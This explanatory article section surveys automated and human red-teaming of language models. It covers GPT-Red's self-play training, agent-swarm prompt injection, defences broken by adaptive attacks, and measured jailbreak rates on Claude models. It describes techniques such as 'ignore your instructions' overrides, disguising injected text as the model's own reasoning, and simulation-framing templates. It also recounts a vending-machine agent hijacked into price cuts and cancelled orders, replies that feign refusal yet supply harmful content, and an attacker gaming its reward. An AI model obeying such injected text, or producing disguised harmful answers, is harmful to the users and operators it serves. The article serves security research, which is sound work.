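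For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms how serious they are. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. The promise covers only when the work begins, so finishing it could still take weeks.

Quick repairs can also be incomplete. Anthropic's new classifier still misses a small share of attempts to use Amazon's technique, though Anthropic considers the resulting answers too vague to help an attacker. AISI expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which is a bigger concern because it suggests that OpenAI had blocked particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

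Even temporary protection can be valuable, because defenders can use the time to repair software or prepare hospitals. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between defenders learning that AI can do something dangerous and attackers being able to use that ability. It cites outside estimates that freely downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. If that gap persists, a company that keeps fixing its safeguards can give defenders some months. After that, an attacker can download a model with similar abilities and won't need a jailbreak.

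## Automated attackers and what is left for people

Companies increasingly automate their red-teaming, using AI to look for new jailbreaks and retest old ones. Public attackers can do this too, so automation could help either side.

Early automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. Later ones learned from their own successes and failures. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using one to find and patch flaws in a browser agent before criminals could exploit them. In July 2026 the company announced a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red.

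### How GPT-Red learns

GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacking model and a group of defending models practise against each other. OpenAI built the attacker from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. Each round of training has the same basic steps:

1. The training program gives a defender an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a user's files. It gives the attacker a harmful goal, such as making the defender send private data to a stranger.
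2. The attacker may change only something that a real outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email or part of a web page.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees what happens, revises them and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker earns nothing for it.
5. The defender then faces the final attack. The attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task.
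6. The program adjusts both models to make the behaviour that earned rewards more likely.

The defender has to finish its task because it could otherwise resist every attack by doing nothing, for example by never opening an email.

As the defenders learn to resist one trick, the attacker has to find another. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to block its current approach, then recovered when the attacker found a new one. Attackers that faced only one defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. The training used roughly as much computing power as the same trial-and-error stage for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

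The attacks became more sophisticated over time. Early in training, the attacker simply told defenders to ignore their instructions. Later it disguised its text as the defender's own reasoning, which worked on GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time. OpenAI describes this kind of attack as new when its model found it, but people had the same idea. In a public contest in late 2025, entrants used fake reasoning in nearly 14,000 submissions, and it was their most successful strategy, according to Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

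OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

### What the 84% and the 13% measure

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated the late-2025 contest. The company reports that GPT-Red, which hadn't trained on these scenarios, succeeded in 84% of them against GPT-5.1, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%.

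The original contest had 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make an agent do something harmful and, usually, leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it. The organisers added GPT-5.1 only for the second main wave, and it received fewer attempts than the other models.

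OpenAI hasn't published figures showing that both sides had the same number of attempts. A difference in attempts alone could produce a gap as large as the one in OpenAI's results. In a hypothetical example, two equally skilled attackers each have a 5% chance of success on every independent try. The one with three tries per scenario would break about 14% of scenarios, and the one with 36 would break about 84%.

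It is also unclear what the 13% measures. OpenAI's announcement gives it as a share of scenarios, but the accompanying paper describes average attack success rates. According to the paper, researchers removed the human-written attacks from the contest data and had AI models write new ones. If the 13% comes from replaying the human attacks, people may have written many of them for other models, and those would do worse on GPT-5.1.

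Being able to test attacks on the defender seems to explain a good part of the gap. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing it first, it did about as well as the people. It did much better when it could try drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of tries, so the special training helped too. OpenAI says in a footnote that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than human red-teamers, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it doesn't consider.

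### Why resistance may not carry over

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, then failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the person talking to the model tries to override rules that its developer set, such as never revealing a PIN. GPT-Red also attacked GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, which use indirect injections, meaning instructions hidden in an email or a web page. It succeeded less than 4% of the time.

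These are excellent results, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same source, so it may be less resistant to other kinds of attack. For example, if a museum trained its riddle chatbot against an attacker that mostly told bedtime stories, the chatbot might become very good at refusing those stories but still give the answer to a child who asked for a crossword clue.

OpenAI tested for this problem by keeping some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and some entire types of task, out of GPT-5.6's training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the set. These tests used indirect injections, so the results aren't strictly comparable with the 0.05% figure. Still, a model may fail quite often on unfamiliar attacks even if it almost never fails on familiar ones.

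GPT-Red also had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that use images, and attacks spread over several turns of conversation. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of their GPT-5.6 tests. Training a model to ignore a stranger's instructions in an email may do little to teach it to refuse a user who wants help with a cyberattack, which is a different skill.

Google DeepMind researchers built a quite different attacker, in which teams of AI agents search for prompt injections together (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*). The agents share notes on a whiteboard and can see the best attacks other teams have found. Some teams start with a strategy that worked in the past.

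The swarm attacked models in 100 invented scenarios, trying in each to make the model take an action unrelated to the user's request. In one, a user wanted to book a tutoring session, and the attack made the assistant record someone's vital signs. The swarm could reliably trick even models that had done well in earlier tests, and every target was much less resistant when a more capable model ran the attack.

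Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless actions to test whether a model obeys the right person rather than whether it recognises danger. A model that records a heart rate on an attacker's instruction might still refuse to send the attacker the user's passwords. The researchers also turned off Gemini's external protections. The attack success rates therefore don't measure how likely a criminal is to hijack a real product. However, an attacker could sometimes combine several harmless actions into a harmful one.

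### A program against a crowd

Nine months before OpenAI announced GPT-Red, people had done better than an automated attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' creators had reported that almost no attacks got through. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

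One of the defences trained a model on examples of earlier attacks. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against it only 2% of the time, but an automated search that learned from each failure succeeded 96% of the time. The paper's title refers to the advantage an attacker has in being able to study a finished defence, while its designer has to guess what the attacker will do.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The entrants beat every challenge. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, people succeeded in 100% of cases and the automated search in 69%.

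The 100% is the combined result of all the entrants, so it doesn't mean that each one was better than the program. A company that used only the program would have missed nearly a third of the successes, but it might have missed more by hiring one entrant at random instead.

Automated attackers probably improved a lot between October 2025 and July 2026. The 2025 search relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, while GPT-Red started from a newer model and was then trained specially for the job. But the two comparisons don't show that machines overtook people in that time, because neither tested GPT-Red against a skilled person with the same target and the same amount of time. The first tested whether anyone in a crowd could break a particular defence, and the second used a different model, different tasks and an uncertain number of attempts.

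Other comparisons have similar problems. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 1,674 people who made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. If participants chose when to automate, they may have automated the challenges that suited it, or the better participants may have automated more often.

By autumn 2026, Kurakin and colleagues thought that human red-teaming might be close to its limit on some models. Recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude failed on less than 1% of attacks taken from Gray Swan's contests. But people had written those attacks for earlier tests, so the low failure rate shows that the new models resist old attacks. It is weak evidence of what the same people would find with a week to attack the new models directly.

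Companies still pay for human contests. Gray Swan ran its prompt injection contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a report on a Reflection AI model.

### A cheap attacker and three Anthropic models

Automated attacks don't require OpenAI's budget. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) attacked Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.1 using freely downloadable models whose refusals had been removed. Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, started with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults and copyright infringement to cyberattacks and child abuse.

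All three models faced two kinds of attack. In a tree search, the attacker tried several versions of a request, kept the most promising ones and developed them further. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrote the request only once, to make it sound more acceptable. Five AI judges from different companies then assessed the apparent successes, and an attack counted only if at least four rated the reply harmful.

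| | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search succeeded | 5.02% | 8.52% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion succeeded | 0.42% | 3.00% | 7.63% |
| Both methods combined | 2.72% | 5.76% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 56.1% | 91.0% | 76.4% |
| Tree search succeeded, counting only replies | 9.74% | 10.13% | 12.07% |

Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst overall. One-shot persuasion worked on it about 18 times as often as on Fable 5. But Fable 5 gave no reply to nearly half of the attempts, and a blank reply can't be harmful. When Franco counted only attempts that drew a reply, the tree search worked almost as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, and one-shot persuasion still worked more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5.

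Although Fable 5.1 was worse in some areas, it did better than Fable 5 on child safety, where the tree search succeeded on 5.5% of requests, down from 10.2%. Opus 4.8 was by far the weakest of the three on cybersecurity. A company choosing a model for a school could therefore sensibly pick a different one from a company choosing for a software team.

Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer model than the one used against the other two, which may have made Fable 5.1 look worse. Nobody has rerun the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker. The ranking also depends on how strict the judging is. Opus 4.8 did worst if one or two judges' votes were enough, and Fable 5.1 did worst under any stricter rule. Fable 5 did best under every rule. The study didn't model all the protections around a finished product, such as monitoring, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

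Even so, the two methods produced 2,610 confirmed harmful replies from the three models without a human expert writing any of the attacks. FAR.AI's toolkit had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Franco counted success on any single request, which is much easier to achieve. Old tricks such as encoding a request worked in only 17 of nearly 47,000 attempts on Fable 5 and 80 of the same number on Opus 4.8, so companies seem to have fixed some well-known weaknesses.

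### Who gains from automation

Large companies can use far more computing power for attacks than almost any outsider. They can also start before release and see more of what the model under attack is doing. GPT-Red, for example, could often read the defending model's full record of its work, including the probability it assigned to each word. Most importantly, a company can train its next model on every attack it finds, while an outsider who finds the same attack can only use it, sell it or report it.

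Companies can also keep their best automated attackers private. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers withhold their attack programs for fear of misuse. The team found only one open program it could reproduce, and that program rarely succeeded even against older models.

But outsiders don't need the best attacker. Franco's models ran on the institute's own hardware, and Pliny the Liberator claimed to have used several AI agents together against Fable 5. An outsider also needs only one success, which others can then copy. Kurakin and colleagues found that more capable models make better attackers, so a product tested in July may face stronger attackers by December. Companies can update its safeguards, but they have to keep doing so for as long as people use it.

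Much depends on whether companies and outside attackers find the same flaws. If a model has 1,000 weaknesses and an automated attacker helps the company fix 990, ten remain. An outsider who discovers one of the original 1,000 at random has a 1% chance of finding one that still works. If 100 outsiders each discover one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

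Outsiders don't search at random, though. The 63% is too high if they use AI models similar to the company's, because they will tend to find weaknesses that the company has already fixed, and too low if they search in ways that the company's attacker never learned. Automation therefore probably gives well-funded companies an advantage over people who run ordinary tools, but protects them less from someone with an original idea. A small developer that can't afford anything like GPT-Red has less of an advantage even over people with ordinary tools.

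### What people still do

People decide what an automated attacker should look for. OpenAI's engineers chose GPT-Red's goals, the parts of each scenario it could change and the rules for a valid attack. If nobody lists bad advice to a grieving user among the goals, the attacker won't search for it, however much computing power it has. The choice of goals also affects the results, so Franco's success rates would have been different if the list had left out insults or given more weight to weapons.

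Original ideas still often come from individuals. In the late-2025 contest, one entrant wrote 63 successful attacks from a single template that presented the conversation as a simulation. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Given the template, an automated attacker could have written the 63 variations in minutes. Automated attackers can also find new ideas, as GPT-Red did with fake reasoning, so people may not keep this advantage for long.

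Judging the results is harder to automate. Franco's strictest AI judge rated 20% of the apparent successes harmful, while the most lenient rated 66.5% harmful. A person still had to read some of the replies in full. In a small sample, about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, and these usually went on to supply the harmful material anyway. One reply, which would have passed for a refusal on its first line alone, described the request as emotional abuse and then listed the manipulative tactics as things "to recognise".

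Automated attackers can also learn to raise their scores without breaking the model. Nasr and colleagues found that one did so by repeating the same text many times, which makes a language model more likely to echo it. They checked all their attacks by hand to exclude such tricks. Problems like these may help explain why some of the Chinese testers interviewed by Ren and colleagues distrusted automated tools. Companies still need specialists to judge technical answers, as OpenAI did with o1's biology procedures.

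*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* proposes that an AI agent run the tests while a human operator sets the strategy. That would spare people a lot of repetitive and unpleasant work, including writing thousands of messages in the voice of a child in distress. But beginners often learn by trying simple attacks and seeing why they fail. If companies leave all of those attacks to machines, they may find it harder to train the experts needed to direct the machines. Gray Swan's chief executive already thinks fewer people are able and willing to test the most advanced models.
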